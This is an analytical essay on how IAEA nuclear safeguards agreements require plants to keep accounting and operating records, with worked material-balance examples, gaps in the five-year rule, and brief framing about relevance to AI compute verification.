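# Record retention rules in nuclear safeguards agreements, and what they offer for verifying AI compute

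## Nuclear safeguards and the material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-related body, uses nuclear safeguards to check whether states keep their promises about nuclear material. Most of those promises come from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 1970. The treaty requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material (mainly uranium, plutonium and thorium) in its peaceful activities. The state does so by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

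Bookkeeping is central to nuclear safeguards. A plant keeps a ledger of its nuclear material, and its staff periodically measure what is actually there. The two amounts rarely match exactly. To explain the difference, people have to check old weighing slips, laboratory results and calibration data, so the rules on how long plants must keep these records are part of the safeguards themselves. Researchers have proposed similar accounts to verify how much computing AI developers do, and the nuclear experience is relevant to those proposals too.

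The safeguards system is large, but it has few inspectors for the number of sites it covers. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and smaller locations, an average of a little over two per place. Inspection frequency varies widely by site, since INFCIRC/153 limits the smallest holders of nuclear material to one routine inspection a year and allows far more at plants that handle plutonium. Still, inspectors are absent from most sites for most of the year and have to work out afterwards what happened there.

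### What safeguards are for

Under paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards aim to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful activities, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. Diversion covers removal for nuclear weapons or other explosive devices, and also removal "for purposes unknown". This considerably lightens the IAEA's burden of proof, because if enough material is unaccounted for, there is a safeguards problem even without evidence that anyone built a bomb or meant to.

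The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. The current values are 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235. Because the uranium figure counts only the isotope, it corresponds to about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment but 125 kg at 20%. Significant quantities allow for unavoidable losses in converting and machining the material, so they are not the same as critical masses (the least material that will sustain a chain reaction).

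The deadline for timely detection depends on how fast a state could turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates that a state that already had tested processes and all the necessary plants would need 7 to 10 days starting from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from low enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first. The IAEA uses these estimates in scheduling inspections. In July 2025, for instance, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month.

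Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance", complemented by containment and surveillance, in practice mostly seals and cameras. This ranking makes sense because only accountancy yields a quantity to compare with the 8 or 25 kg. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector closed it, and a camera shows whether anyone moved a cask across a hall. Under paragraph 30, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's work is the amount of material unaccounted for in each accounting area over a period, with the limits of accuracy of that amount.

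A state's nuclear material records can be accurate and still omit a plant that it never declared. Inspectors therefore distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) lists the search for undeclared material and activities as a separate objective, which calls for a broader range of information and more access to locations. Accountancy mainly serves the narrower task of showing that declared material is still where the state says it is.

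### The operator, the state and the inspector

The facility operator, usually a company or a national laboratory, measures the nuclear material and keeps the records. A state authority collects the operator's information, checks it and sends reports to the IAEA. In some regions, including the European Union, a regional authority does part of this work. The IAEA then sends inspectors, whom the state has individually accepted, to compare the reports with the operator's records and the records with the material.

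The records come in two main kinds. Accounting records make up the ledger, which lists every change in the stock, the measurement results behind each stock-take, and all later adjustments and corrections. Operating records describe how the plant ran and how its staff took measurements. They include calibrations of tanks and instruments, sample analyses, error estimates, the steps of each stock-take, and any investigation of a loss. Both draw on what INFCIRC/153 calls source data, the raw readings and conversion factors used to derive the figures in the ledger.

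The state's reports to the IAEA contain much less detail than the plant's records. Within 30 days of the end of each month, the state must report that month's inventory changes, giving the weight and composition of each lot of material, the date, and concise explanatory notes. It must also send a material balance report within 30 days of a stock-take. Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state a statement of what each material balance area should hold, calculated from those reports. The calibration curves and laboratory sheets normally stay at the plant, where inspectors can examine them. If the plant throws them away, the IAEA still has the totals but can no longer recalculate them.

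The state under suspicion also supplies the accounting records. As a compromise, INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid duplicating it unnecessarily, but also to include independent measurements and observations in its verification. Inspectors may weigh and sample the material, check the operator's instruments and apply their own seals. These checks are needed because the IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion includes overstating shipments and discards, understating receipts or production, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection.

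Old operating records help against the first two of these, because a falsifier has to make them agree with the ledger. A reactor's operating records show how much heat it has produced, which inspectors can use with the associated operating data to estimate how much plutonium has formed in the fuel. Someone who understates the plutonium in the ledger must therefore also understate the reactor's power history and alter any other records that depend on it. Forgery is still possible, but the forger has more documents to get right, provided that they still exist when an inspector asks for them.

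### The terms of the account

The basic unit of safeguards accounting is the material balance area, an area inside or outside a facility where the operator can determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out and can establish the stock inside when necessary. It may be a whole reactor or one section of a larger plant. The IAEA compares the arrangement to a bank's accounts, with an opening balance, additions, withdrawals and a closing balance. The comparison is limited because a bank has an exact record of the money it has credited to a customer, while a plant has to measure its plutonium and can't do so perfectly.

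Operators account for nuclear material in batches. A batch is a portion of material that the operator handles as one unit for accounting purposes and describes by a single set of measurements or specifications. It might be one drum of powder or several similar fuel assemblies. Operators record plutonium in grams of the element, which they usually calculate by weighing a compound, such as plutonium oxide, and multiplying by the fraction of it that is plutonium.

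The book inventory is the amount of material the area should contain, calculated from the last physical inventory and all changes recorded since. These changes include shipments in and out, plutonium that forms in a reactor or decays in storage, and material that plants measure and discard as waste. The physical inventory is the sum of all measured or estimated batches on hand at a given time. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory.

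Discrepancies can also arise when material moves between two material balance areas. A shipper/receiver difference is the quantity the sender states for a batch minus the quantity the receiver measures. In an example from the IAEA's glossary, a drum of uranium dioxide has a stated content of 100 kg but the receiver measures 95 kg, so the difference is 5 kg. The operator records this separately from material unaccounted for (MUF), which makes sense because the cause may lie at the other plant or in transit.

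### One balance, worked through

Suppose that a plant handling plutonium in solution and powder starts a period with 100.0 kg. It receives 50.0 kg and ships 48.0 kg. At the end its staff stop the process, clean out what they can and measure everything they find, which comes to 101.7 kg. In symbols, with PB for the opening physical inventory, X for the increases, Y for the decreases and PE for the closing physical inventory:

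MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE = (100.0 + 50.0 − 48.0) − 101.7 = 102.0 − 101.7 = 0.3 kg

Each of these figures rests on a different set of documents.

| Line | Plutonium (kg) | Accounting record | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100.0 | Batch list from the previous stock-take | Weights, tank readings and laboratory results from that stock-take |
| Receipts | 50.0 | An entry for each batch, with its date and origin | The sender's documents; weighing and sampling on arrival |
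| Shipments | 48.0 | An entry for each batch, with its date and destination | Measurements before dispatch; signed delivery receipts |
| Book inventory | 102.0 | Running total in the general ledger | The three lines above |
| Closing stock | 101.7 | Measurement results for each batch on hand | Calibrations, sample analyses, estimates of material left in the equipment |
| MUF | 0.3 | An adjustment entry | Error estimates; notes of any search for a loss |

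The receipts line assumes that the sender and receiver agree. If the sender had recorded 50.2 kg, the material balance report would show a book inventory of 102.2 kg, a shipper/receiver difference of 0.2 kg, and an adjusted book inventory of 102.0 kg. The MUF would be the same, but there would be a second discrepancy to explain, and the sender's records of it would be in another company's files or in another country.

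Suppose 50 kg of the closing stock is in a tank, as 200 litres of solution with 250 grams of plutonium in each litre. An operator gets the volume by reading a pressure gauge and looking up the result on a calibration curve made earlier, perhaps when the tank was new. The concentration comes from a laboratory sample. If the curve gives a volume one litre too low, the physical inventory omits 0.25 kg of plutonium, which accounts for most of the MUF in this example. An inspector can discover this error from the gauge reading, the curve and the calibration data, but not from the ledger entry alone.

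A MUF of 0.3 kg is less than a twenty-fifth of a significant quantity, and some MUF is normal at a plant of this type. The IAEA distinguishes item facilities from bulk handling facilities. At an item facility, such as most reactors or a store for fuel assemblies, the material stays in countable units that nobody opens. MUF should be zero there, and any other value indicates a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake. A bulk plant processes powder, liquid or gas, and every measurement has some error, so MUF is almost never exactly zero, and repeated zeros would be odd. MUF can even be negative, meaning that the plant appears to have gained plutonium. Operators, state authorities and the IAEA therefore each test the figure against its estimated uncertainty before deciding whether it needs further explanation.

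Some of the missing material may still be in the plant, because powder settles in filters and material plates onto the inside of pipes. The IAEA calls this hold-up, and its accounting principles require operators to declare it as part of the stock. Operators mostly have to estimate it from models, which have larger uncertainties than ordinary accounting measurements. Some of it comes out in routine maintenance. The rest may come out only when workers dismantle the plant, when somebody will want to compare the plutonium in the pipes with the estimates in the old stock-takes.

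### How an old error travels

The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. The second period in the example therefore starts at 101.7 kg, and the 0.3 kg remains as an adjustment in the first period's books. If the plant then receives 40.0 kg and ships 45.0 kg, the book inventory is 96.7 kg. If the staff also measure 96.7 kg, MUF is zero, and anyone who looks at the second period alone will not see the 0.3 kg difference from the first.

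At least three histories would produce exactly these two balances. In one, 0.3 kg is in a filter that nobody measured either time, and the plant actually holds 97.0 kg. In another, the plant under-measured its shipments in the first period, so the plutonium went legitimately to a customer who now has 0.3 kg more than the paperwork shows. In the third, somebody took the plutonium. Evidence from the first period could distinguish them: the filter's maintenance log, the analyses of the outgoing batches, the customer's own measurements, and whatever the cameras and seals recorded.

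The error can also surface late. If the staff clean the filter at the end of the second period and count what they find, the physical inventory rises to 97.0 kg and MUF comes out at minus 0.3 kg. This looks like a new anomaly, but it comes from the first period's stock-take, which left out the filter. INFCIRC/153 allows states to correct their reports later, but each correction must identify the entry to which it pertains, so somebody has to find that stock-take and show the omission. The search may have to go back further, because the opening 100.0 kg was the closing figure of a still earlier period, with its own tanks and samples.

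A small discrepancy in last year's balance is easy to investigate, since the people who did the measuring probably still work at the plant. It is harder when inspectors have to reopen a balance from ten or thirty years ago, perhaps because small differences have accumulated or because a state has declared its past production for the first time. The model agreement requires plants to keep their records for at least five years, but plants carry the figures from one opening stock to the next for as long as they hold material. A figure may therefore still be in use after the records behind it have been discarded.

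## The five-year rule in comprehensive safeguards agreements

The five-year minimum comes from paragraph 53 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), the model text for these agreements. The paragraph is a single sentence, which calls for a clause in each agreement on keeping the records for "at least five years".

INFCIRC/153 is not itself binding. Most of its paragraphs open with "The Agreement should provide", and a state takes on the duty to retain records only when its own agreement, with a matching article, enters into force. That agreement lasts as long as the state remains a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which for most states means indefinitely. Paragraph 51 obliges the state to arrange for records in each material balance area, so the state has to use a law or a licence to make operators keep them for five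 years. If an operator goes out of business, the state must still make the records available to the IAEA.

### What the records must contain

Paragraphs 56 to 58 list the contents of the accounting and operating records, and nearly every item gives an inspector something to test.

| Paragraph | What the plant records | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| 56(a), 57 | Every inventory change, batch by batch, with its date, origin and destination | The book inventory on any past date; whether the other plant recorded the same transfer |
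| 56(b) | All measurement results used for the physical inventory | Whether the batches add up to the total that the state reported |
| 56(c) | All adjustments and corrections | Whether someone changed an earlier figure, and by how much |
| 57 | Identification, batch data and source data for each batch | Whether the raw readings really give the weight in the ledger |
| 58(a) | Operating data used to establish changes in quantity and composition | Whether the recorded production or loss fits the way the plant ran |
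| 58(b) | Calibrations, sample analyses, quality control and error estimates | Whether an instrument read high or low; whether measurement error could explain the MUF |
| 58(c) | The sequence of steps in preparing and taking the physical inventory | Whether staff missed a vessel or counted one twice |
| 58(d) | What staff did to find the cause and size of an accidental or unmeasured loss | Whether the plant investigated at the time or explained the loss only later |

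Paragraph 58 applies "as appropriate", so some of these duties depend on the plant. A store for sealed fuel assemblies, for example, does not need tank calibrations. Paragraph 55 requires the measurement system behind the reports to conform to the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality. These standards change, so anyone who re-examines an old material balance also needs to know how well the plant could measure at the time.

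The error estimates in paragraph 58(b) have to separate random from systematic error. The distinction matters for old records because random errors vary between measurements and partly cancel, while a systematic error, such as a wrong calibration curve, pushes every result the same way. Suppose a plant measures its outgoing plutonium solution in the tank from the earlier example, with a curve that reads one litre low and so misses 0.25 kg of plutonium per batch. On a 50 kg batch this is half a percent, which the receiver might attribute to its own measurement error. With four such batches a year, the plant's books overstate its stock by a further 1 kg every year, and after eight years the accumulated MUF is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

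If the staff recalibrate the tank in the eighth year and find the fault, they have an innocent explanation for the 8 kg. To confirm it, inspectors would need the readings for all 32 batches, since the fault may have begun later than the plant supposes or explain only part of the gap. The five-year rule guarantees only the readings for the last 20 batches. Inspectors at Japan's Tokai plant later faced a much larger search of this kind.

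### Records and reports

The reports a state sends to the IAEA are extracts from these records. Paragraph 63 sets 30-day deadlines for inventory change reports and material balance reports. A material balance report contains the lines of the balance, from opening stock to material unaccounted for (MUF), and a list of every batch on hand.

Paragraph 57 requires the plant's records to show, for each batch, the identification of the material, the batch data (the weight of each element and, where relevant, its isotopic composition) and the source data. Inventory change reports, covered in paragraph 64, and the list attached to a material balance report include only the identification and the batch data. The source data therefore never have to leave the plant, although a state must add concise notes that use the operating data to explain inventory changes.

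The forms in the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), a draft for safeguards in the United Kingdom, illustrate how little a report contains. On the form for a physical inventory, the 50 kg of plutonium in the example tank would take up one line, with a batch name, a few letters of code for a nitrate solution in a tank, and a weight of 50,000 grams. The line would omit the 200 litres, the pressure reading and the laboratory's measurement of 250 grams per litre. From the report, IAEA staff in Vienna could check that the line agreed with the total, but not that the tank had held 50 kg.

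This division is deliberate. Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA require only the minimum information it needs for its task, and paragraph 5 obliges it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Process data can reveal a good deal about how a company makes its fuel. Instead, IAEA inspectors get access to the plant, where they may look for the causes of MUF and shipper/receiver differences. The IAEA may also ask the state at any time to amplify or clarify a report.

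Examining records at the plant takes inspectors' time. For a fast breeder reactor, the European Commission's draft assumed 45 days of IAEA inspection effort a year, including 20 for examining records. For a plant making fuel from plutonium and uranium, it assumed 500 days, including 40 for records, with much of the rest for measurements and samples. Records take up a much larger share of the work at a reactor because the material there is mostly in items that inspectors can count.

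INFCIRC/153 sets no retention period for the IAEA's own files, but it does impose record-keeping duties that have no end date. Paragraph 12 requires the IAEA to maintain records of each transfer of safeguarded material out of a state. Paragraph 41 requires it to compile a single inventory of all the state's safeguarded material from the initial report, and to update it from later reports and its own verification. These duties imply a continuous run of totals back to the start of safeguards, but they do not settle how long the IAEA must keep each individual report or an inspector's working papers.

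### From two years to five

Five years was an increase over the IAEA's earlier safeguards system, set out in the 1968 document INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, which required only that "All records shall be retained for at least two years." The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* also reprints this document. The IAEA still applies safeguards based on it under agreements that cover only specified material, plants or other items. In the tank example, a two-year rule would guarantee the readings for 8 of the 32 batches.

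The older system also left far more to negotiation. It divided records into the same two types, accounting and operating, but did not list what either should contain. The state proposed a system of records for each plant, and the IAEA reviewed the proposal before the plant had to start keeping them. INFCIRC/153 specified the contents in advance, including calibration data, and lengthened the retention period.

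A committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors, the body of member states that approves safeguards agreements, wrote the new text. According to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016), representatives of about 50 member states held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971. There are also personal accounts of the drafting, including one by the West German diplomat Werner Ungerer in *Safeguards*, a series of five articles by participants. However, there seems to be no available record of why the committee chose five years rather than three or ten.

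If the reason for the five-year period was written down, it is probably in a detailed review of the negotiations that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency released in 1996. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), the review dates from 1984 and was confidential until its release. It was meant to establish whether the drafters had intended safeguards to cover undeclared material as well, a more pressing question at the time than how long plants should keep records. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, and former inspectors were saying publicly that they could check only what a state declared.

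A change in reporting between the two documents may explain the longer retention period, though this is only a guess. Under INFCIRC/66, states sent the IAEA regular operating reports on how they had used each plant, in addition to accounting reports. INFCIRC/153 dropped the operating reports and kept only accounting reports, with their short notes, and special reports on possible losses or unexpected changes in containment. More of the evidence about how a plant had run therefore stayed at the plant, which would have been a reason to keep it there longer. It is just as possible that the delegates adopted a period familiar from ordinary business records, or chose one midway between two proposals.

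### What the rule leaves open

Paragraph 53 does not specify when the five years begin. They could run from the day someone makes a record, the close of the material balance it belongs to, or the day the material leaves. The starting point may not matter much for a delivery note, but it does for a calibration. Suppose a plant calibrates a tank in 2010 and still uses the curve for a stock-take in 2020. If the period runs from the making of each record, the plant could discard the calibration data in 2015 and would then have to keep the 2020 readings until 2025, even though the data needed to check them was gone before they were taken. The IAEA could reasonably reply that a curve in use is a current record whatever its date. That is surely the better reading, but it is not written in the paragraph.

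Paragraph 8 lets a state keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to the IAEA, provided it remains available there for further examination. This condition has no time limit. The drafters could have applied it to source data, which also stay with the state, but they chose a five-year rule instead.

INFCIRC/153 also does not regulate what happens to records after the five years. The rule is accurately described as a minimum, since a state may keep its records longer. But an operator may also destroy them without warning the IAEA, offering it copies or passing the files to a national archive. There is no exception for records that bear on a discrepancy still under investigation, whereas a court would expect a company being sued to keep relevant records. In an urgent case the IAEA's Board could probably intervene under paragraph 18, which allows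 it to call on a state to take action that is essential for verification. But the Director General would first have to report the problem to the Board, and someone would have to know that the records were about to be destroyed.

Paragraph 74 lets inspectors examine the records "kept pursuant to" paragraphs 51 to 58, which leaves some question about whether they can examine records older than five years. An operator with twenty-year-old laboratory books could argue that these are now private papers. This argument looks weak, because paragraph 53 sets only a minimum retention period. The IAEA may also make a special inspection when the information from a state is inadequate, and this can include access to additional information. But a special inspection would be a heavy-handed way to obtain a laboratory book, and in practice inspectors would presumably ask for it first.

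INFCIRC/153 also does not prescribe paper, tape or any file format for the records, though the state must help inspectors examine them, particularly if they are not in English, French, Russian or Spanish. The records must show source data, but the plant does not have to keep the original slips and printouts. An operator might type the readings into a database, discard the slips and still comply. The database is enough for checking arithmetic, but it is a weaker defence against forgery because a typed-in number carries no trace of the instrument that produced it.

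The IAEA has since suggested answers to several of these questions. Its *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) includes a model regulation that states can adapt for their own law. The regulation would require operators to keep accounting and operating records, reports and source documents for at least five years after they are created or after all nuclear material is removed from the plant, whichever is later. Operators would have to keep the records in English as well as the national language, and make them available to the national authority at any time.

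The words "whichever is later" can extend retention by decades. Suppose a plant has a laboratory sheet from 1991 and ships out its last nuclear material in 2030. If the five years ran from the date of the sheet, the operator could throw it away in 1996. Under the model regulation, the operator has to keep it until 2035. Because some plutonium stays in pipes and filters until workers dismantle a plant, the final five years may not begin until the dismantling is well advanced. The European rule also counts from the material's departure.

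On this point the model regulation is much closer than paragraph 53 to what inspectors need, but it is only advice. The IAEA states that the guide has no legal status and does not add to anyone's obligations, so a state can ignore it and let its operators discard records after five years without breaking its agreement.

### How Subsidiary Arrangements can fill the gaps

The state and the IAEA can make binding decisions on such details in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a second, more technical document. Under paragraph 39, the arrangements specify how the agreement's procedures will work in practice, and under paragraph 51, they describe the records for each material balance area. The two sides should try to bring the arrangements into force within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force. They can later change the arrangements by mutual consent without amending the agreement, and according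 to the IAEA's general guidance for states, the Board does not have to approve the arrangements.

Subsidiary Arrangements have a General Part, which applies to the whole state, and a separate attachment for each plant. A retention period would fit most naturally in the attachment. At a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, the attachment could require the operator to keep a tank's calibration data for as long as the tank is in service. At a store for sealed items, five years from each entry might be enough. The words "at least" in paragraph 53 allow the parties to agree on a longer period.

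States rarely publish these documents, which makes the European Commission's 1979 draft useful. It concerned the United Kingdom, a nuclear-weapon state that had accepted safeguards voluntarily, but the Commission described the draft's General Part as fully comparable with the one for the European Community's seven members without nuclear weapons. Under the draft, the IAEA may ask for clarification of a report as long as the plant retains the relevant records "as specified in Attachment concerned", so each plant's attachment would set its retention periods. The Community would normally send its accounting reports to the IAEA on magnetic tape, with a deadline of 60 days instead of 30.

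The draft's clause on clarification limits the IAEA's right to ask about a report to the period for which the operator must keep the records. INFCIRC/153 sets no time limit on that right. The limit is fair to operators, who can hardly answer questions about records they were free to discard. But a short retention period would then leave the IAEA little time to ask questions, as well as little time to examine the records.

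Both sides must agree to Subsidiary Arrangements, which limits what the arrangements can achieve. A state can refuse to go beyond five years from the date of each record, and the IAEA would find it hard to insist because the safeguards agreement itself requires no more, so the method works best with states that have little to hide.

### States with small quantities protocols

The five-year rule does not currently operate in many states because they have small quantities protocols, which suspend most of the detailed procedures in their safeguards agreements. A state may conclude such a protocol if it has no nuclear plants and very little nuclear material. It may hold no more than 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium together, with a weighting for enrichment, and no more than 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Separate limits apply to depleted uranium and thorium. These states typically use the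 material for shielding in hospitals and for components in industrial equipment.

The standard protocol dates from 1974. In 2005 the Board decided that it was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text that suspends fewer procedures. The IAEA's general guidance marks the paragraphs in the detailed part of INFCIRC/153 that still apply under the revised text. Paragraphs 51 to 58, which cover records, are unmarked, so the records provisions remain suspended, including the five-year rule. They must also be suspended under the original text, because the 2005 revision restored some procedures and suspended no new ones. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Guide for States with Small Quantities Protocols* fits this reading, because its summary of what these states owe under each version contains no duty to retain records for a set time.

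Both versions keep the general duty to maintain a national system of accounting for and control of nuclear material. A state could hardly run such a system without records, so in practice it must keep some. But no international rule requires it to record particular information or keep the records for a set time. A state could set such a rule itself, and would do so by adopting the IAEA's model regulation, which covers small users of nuclear material as well as plants.

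The gap causes more difficulty under the revised protocol than under the original. A state with the revised text must send an initial report on all its nuclear material, admit inspectors to verify it and answer requests for clarification. Inspectors may therefore ask where a quantity of uranium came from, but the agreement does not oblige the state to have kept the import papers. If the report is true, the quantities are small, since 1 kg of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity. Old purchase and shipping records would be most useful for checking whether the report is complete.

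The original text causes greater difficulty, and not only with records, because it requires no initial report and doesn't let the IAEA inspect to confirm that the state qualifies for the protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the IAEA reached a safeguards conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024. The other 15 all had protocols based on the original text.

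A state also stops qualifying for its protocol, under the revised text, as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. The suspended procedures then take effect, including paragraph 53, so the state must keep five years of records from that point on. For the earlier decades, when the state was importing and using small amounts of material, inspectors will have only the records that hospitals, universities and factories happened to keep.

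## The Additional Protocol: access to records without a retention period

The model Additional Protocol lets inspectors examine certain records at places that ordinary safeguards barely cover, such as uranium mines and factories making centrifuge parts, but it has no clause on keeping records and sets no retention period. The closest thing to a retention rule is Article 1, which applies the provisions of the state's safeguards agreement where they are "relevant to and compatible with" the Protocol.

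The IAEA published the model text in 1997 as INFCIRC/540, after discoveries of undeclared nuclear work earlier in the decade. Only a state with a safeguards agreement can conclude a protocol based on this text. By the end of 2024, more than 140 states had one in force.

### What states declare

Article 2 requires a state to describe much more of its nuclear industry than the material accounts do. The state must describe every building on each nuclear site, the scale of work at factories making items such as centrifuge rotor tubes, the capacity of its uranium mines, and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even research that involves no nuclear material. It must also declare its nuclear plans for the next ten years, material the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, certain wastes, and larger stocks of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment.

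Under Article 3, the state must submit most of its first declarations within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and updates covering the previous calendar year by 15 May each year. It must report exports of listed equipment within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

Little of the information that states declare under the protocol is material accounting. For mines, impure uranium and some exempted material, Article 2 expressly says that the state need not provide detailed material accountancy. A rotor factory has no MUF to calculate, so the IAEA has to compare the state's declaration with its other information. Export declarations come closest to the accounting for nuclear shipments, which both the shipper and the receiver record. The exporting state declares the item, the quantity and the intended destination, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them. The importing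 state has 60 days to answer, but Article 2 sets no limit on how long after the shipment the IAEA may ask.

A declaration can also remain valid after its supporting records are gone. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the IAEA assumes that an earlier entry is still valid if a yearly update does not mention it. A 2005 description of a workshop may therefore still be current in 2026, much as a plant's opening balance carries forward an old stock-take.

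### Whether the five-year rule carries over

The five-year clause in INFCIRC/153 covers "the records", meaning those the state must arrange to have kept for each material balance area. A rotor factory has no nuclear material, so it has no material balance area and no such records. Could Article 1 still extend the clause to the factory's production and shipping files?

The five-year minimum arguably applies to those files. Inspectors have a right to examine them, which is of little use if the factory may shred them first. The minimum would support that right and conflicts with nothing in the Protocol. The negotiating history helps this reading a little. In *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010), Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck conclude that relevant, non-conflicting provisions of a safeguards agreement apply even though the Protocol does not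 repeat them, and give the clause on how long the agreement lasts as an example. Germany accepted the final wording of Article 1 only on condition that the IAEA's Secretariat confirmed that such provisions could also apply with the necessary changes. On that basis, a lawyer might argue for reading "material balance area" as "location".

The case against seems stronger to me than that, because the clause fixes how long to keep records that other paragraphs require, and no paragraph requires a factory without nuclear material to keep any. Extending the clause to such factories would create a new duty for private companies, and the negotiators were wary of such duties. Rosenthal and colleagues describe long arguments over whether governments had the legal power to demand information from firms outside the regulated nuclear industry. As a result, a state has to make only "every reasonable effort"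 to report on sensitive private research. I find it hard to believe that the same delegates imposed a record-keeping duty on those firms without mentioning it.

The committee nearly settled the question. Its chairman's draft of October 1996 would have sorted the provisions of INFCIRC/153 into lists, according to whether they applied to the Protocol, applied with additions, were superseded by it or did not apply. The United States asked the committee to drop the lists for the sake of flexibility, and it did, so the delegates did not have to review all 116 paragraphs or decide where the five-year clause belonged. Rosenthal and colleagues do not mention the clause in their analysis of Article 1, and no other published legal commentary seems to address it.

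Some of the places that states declare under the Additional Protocol hold nuclear material, and the five-year rule covers a few more records there. When the IAEA exempts a quantity of uranium from safeguards, the plant records the exemption in its ledger as a decrease and must keep that entry for five years. The state must still declare the exempted uranium every year. In a state with a small quantities protocol, Article 1 cannot carry the five-year rule over to the Additional Protocol, because the small quantities protocol suspends that rule.

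Here too, the IAEA and a state could agree on a retention period in Subsidiary Arrangements. Under Article 13, either side can call for arrangements on how to apply the Protocol's measures, but a reluctant state could object that a retention period would add a new obligation rather than specify how to apply an existing one.

### Which records inspectors may examine

The Protocol calls its visits "complementary access" to distinguish them from inspections. Article 6 lists what inspectors may do at each type of location, and their access to records varies a good deal from one type to another.

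| Location | Purpose of the visit | Records that Article 6 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | To check, selectively, that there is no undeclared material or activity | None |
| Decommissioned plants | To confirm that the plant is out of use as declared | None |
| Mines, and places with impure uranium, exempted material or certain wastes | To check, selectively, that there is no undeclared material or activity | Records of the material's quantities, origin and disposition |
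| Declared research without nuclear material, equipment factories, importers of listed equipment | To resolve a question or inconsistency | Production and shipping records relevant to safeguards |
| Other places that the IAEA specifies | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | None, though the state may agree to further measures |

The lack of records in the first row is more of a problem at a decommissioned plant than at a working one. Inspectors can already examine a working plant's accounting and operating records during ordinary inspections, but at a decommissioned plant the five years may have run out and the building may be empty.

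During the negotiations, the IAEA held that it already had a right to old records. In a 1996 outline, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, the Secretariat listed access to "existing historical accounting and operating records" from before a safeguards agreement entered into force. It classed this access as a measure under existing legal authority, so the new Protocol did not need to provide it. The Secretariat planned to request such records when it needed them to check a state's declarations, particularly the initial report. In field trials of environmental sampling, old operating records had helped to explain traces that did not match a site's declared current work.

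This supports the view that inspectors may look at records more than five years old. However, it is only the Secretariat's view, and the outline says that such entries do not define or alter what safeguards agreements require. The word "existing" also matters, because the Secretariat was asking to see whatever records had survived.

The IAEA needs a question or inconsistency to get access to factories and research centres, and it may base its question on any information it has. South Korea proposed limiting the grounds for environmental sampling at such places to information from the state's own submissions and from earlier access. The Secretariat objected that this would rule out open sources, and no other state supported the proposal. A foreign company's invoice or a newspaper article may therefore prompt a question about a factory years after the factory shipped the goods.

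### Notice and managed access

The IAEA must normally give the state at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. It can cut the notice to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for a place on a nuclear site that inspectors want to see during an inspection or a visit to verify the plant's design. Article 6 lists no records for inspectors to examine at these places. A factory whose shipping files they want to see normally has at least a day to prepare.

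The state may get more warning than the formal notice period, because the IAEA must give it a chance to explain before asking for access to resolve a question, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. This is fair to the state, and an explanation may make the visit unnecessary. But the state and the company may then know for weeks before the visit which documents matter, and the Protocol does not prohibit destroying them in the meantime.

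Article 7 also lets a state request managed access, which means arrangements to protect commercial secrets or information that could help others build weapons, or to meet safety or security requirements. These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. In the United States, officials accompanying the inspectors may remove sensitive papers from offices and cover displays or equipment. If the inspectors then can't achieve their aims, the officials must make every reasonable effort to offer another way.

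### The three-year rule in the United States

Because the Protocol sets no retention period, states have to set one in their own law, and the United States has chosen one shorter than five years. The US rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Additional Protocol Regulations (APR)* (2008), apply mainly to uranium mining, equipment manufacturing and fuel-cycle research without nuclear material. They exclude locations under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear plants, and those of several government departments.

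Section 786.2 requires anyone who must submit a report under these rules to keep all the supporting documents used to prepare it. The period is three years from the report's due date or from its submission, whichever is later:

End of retention = later of (due date, submission date) + 3 years

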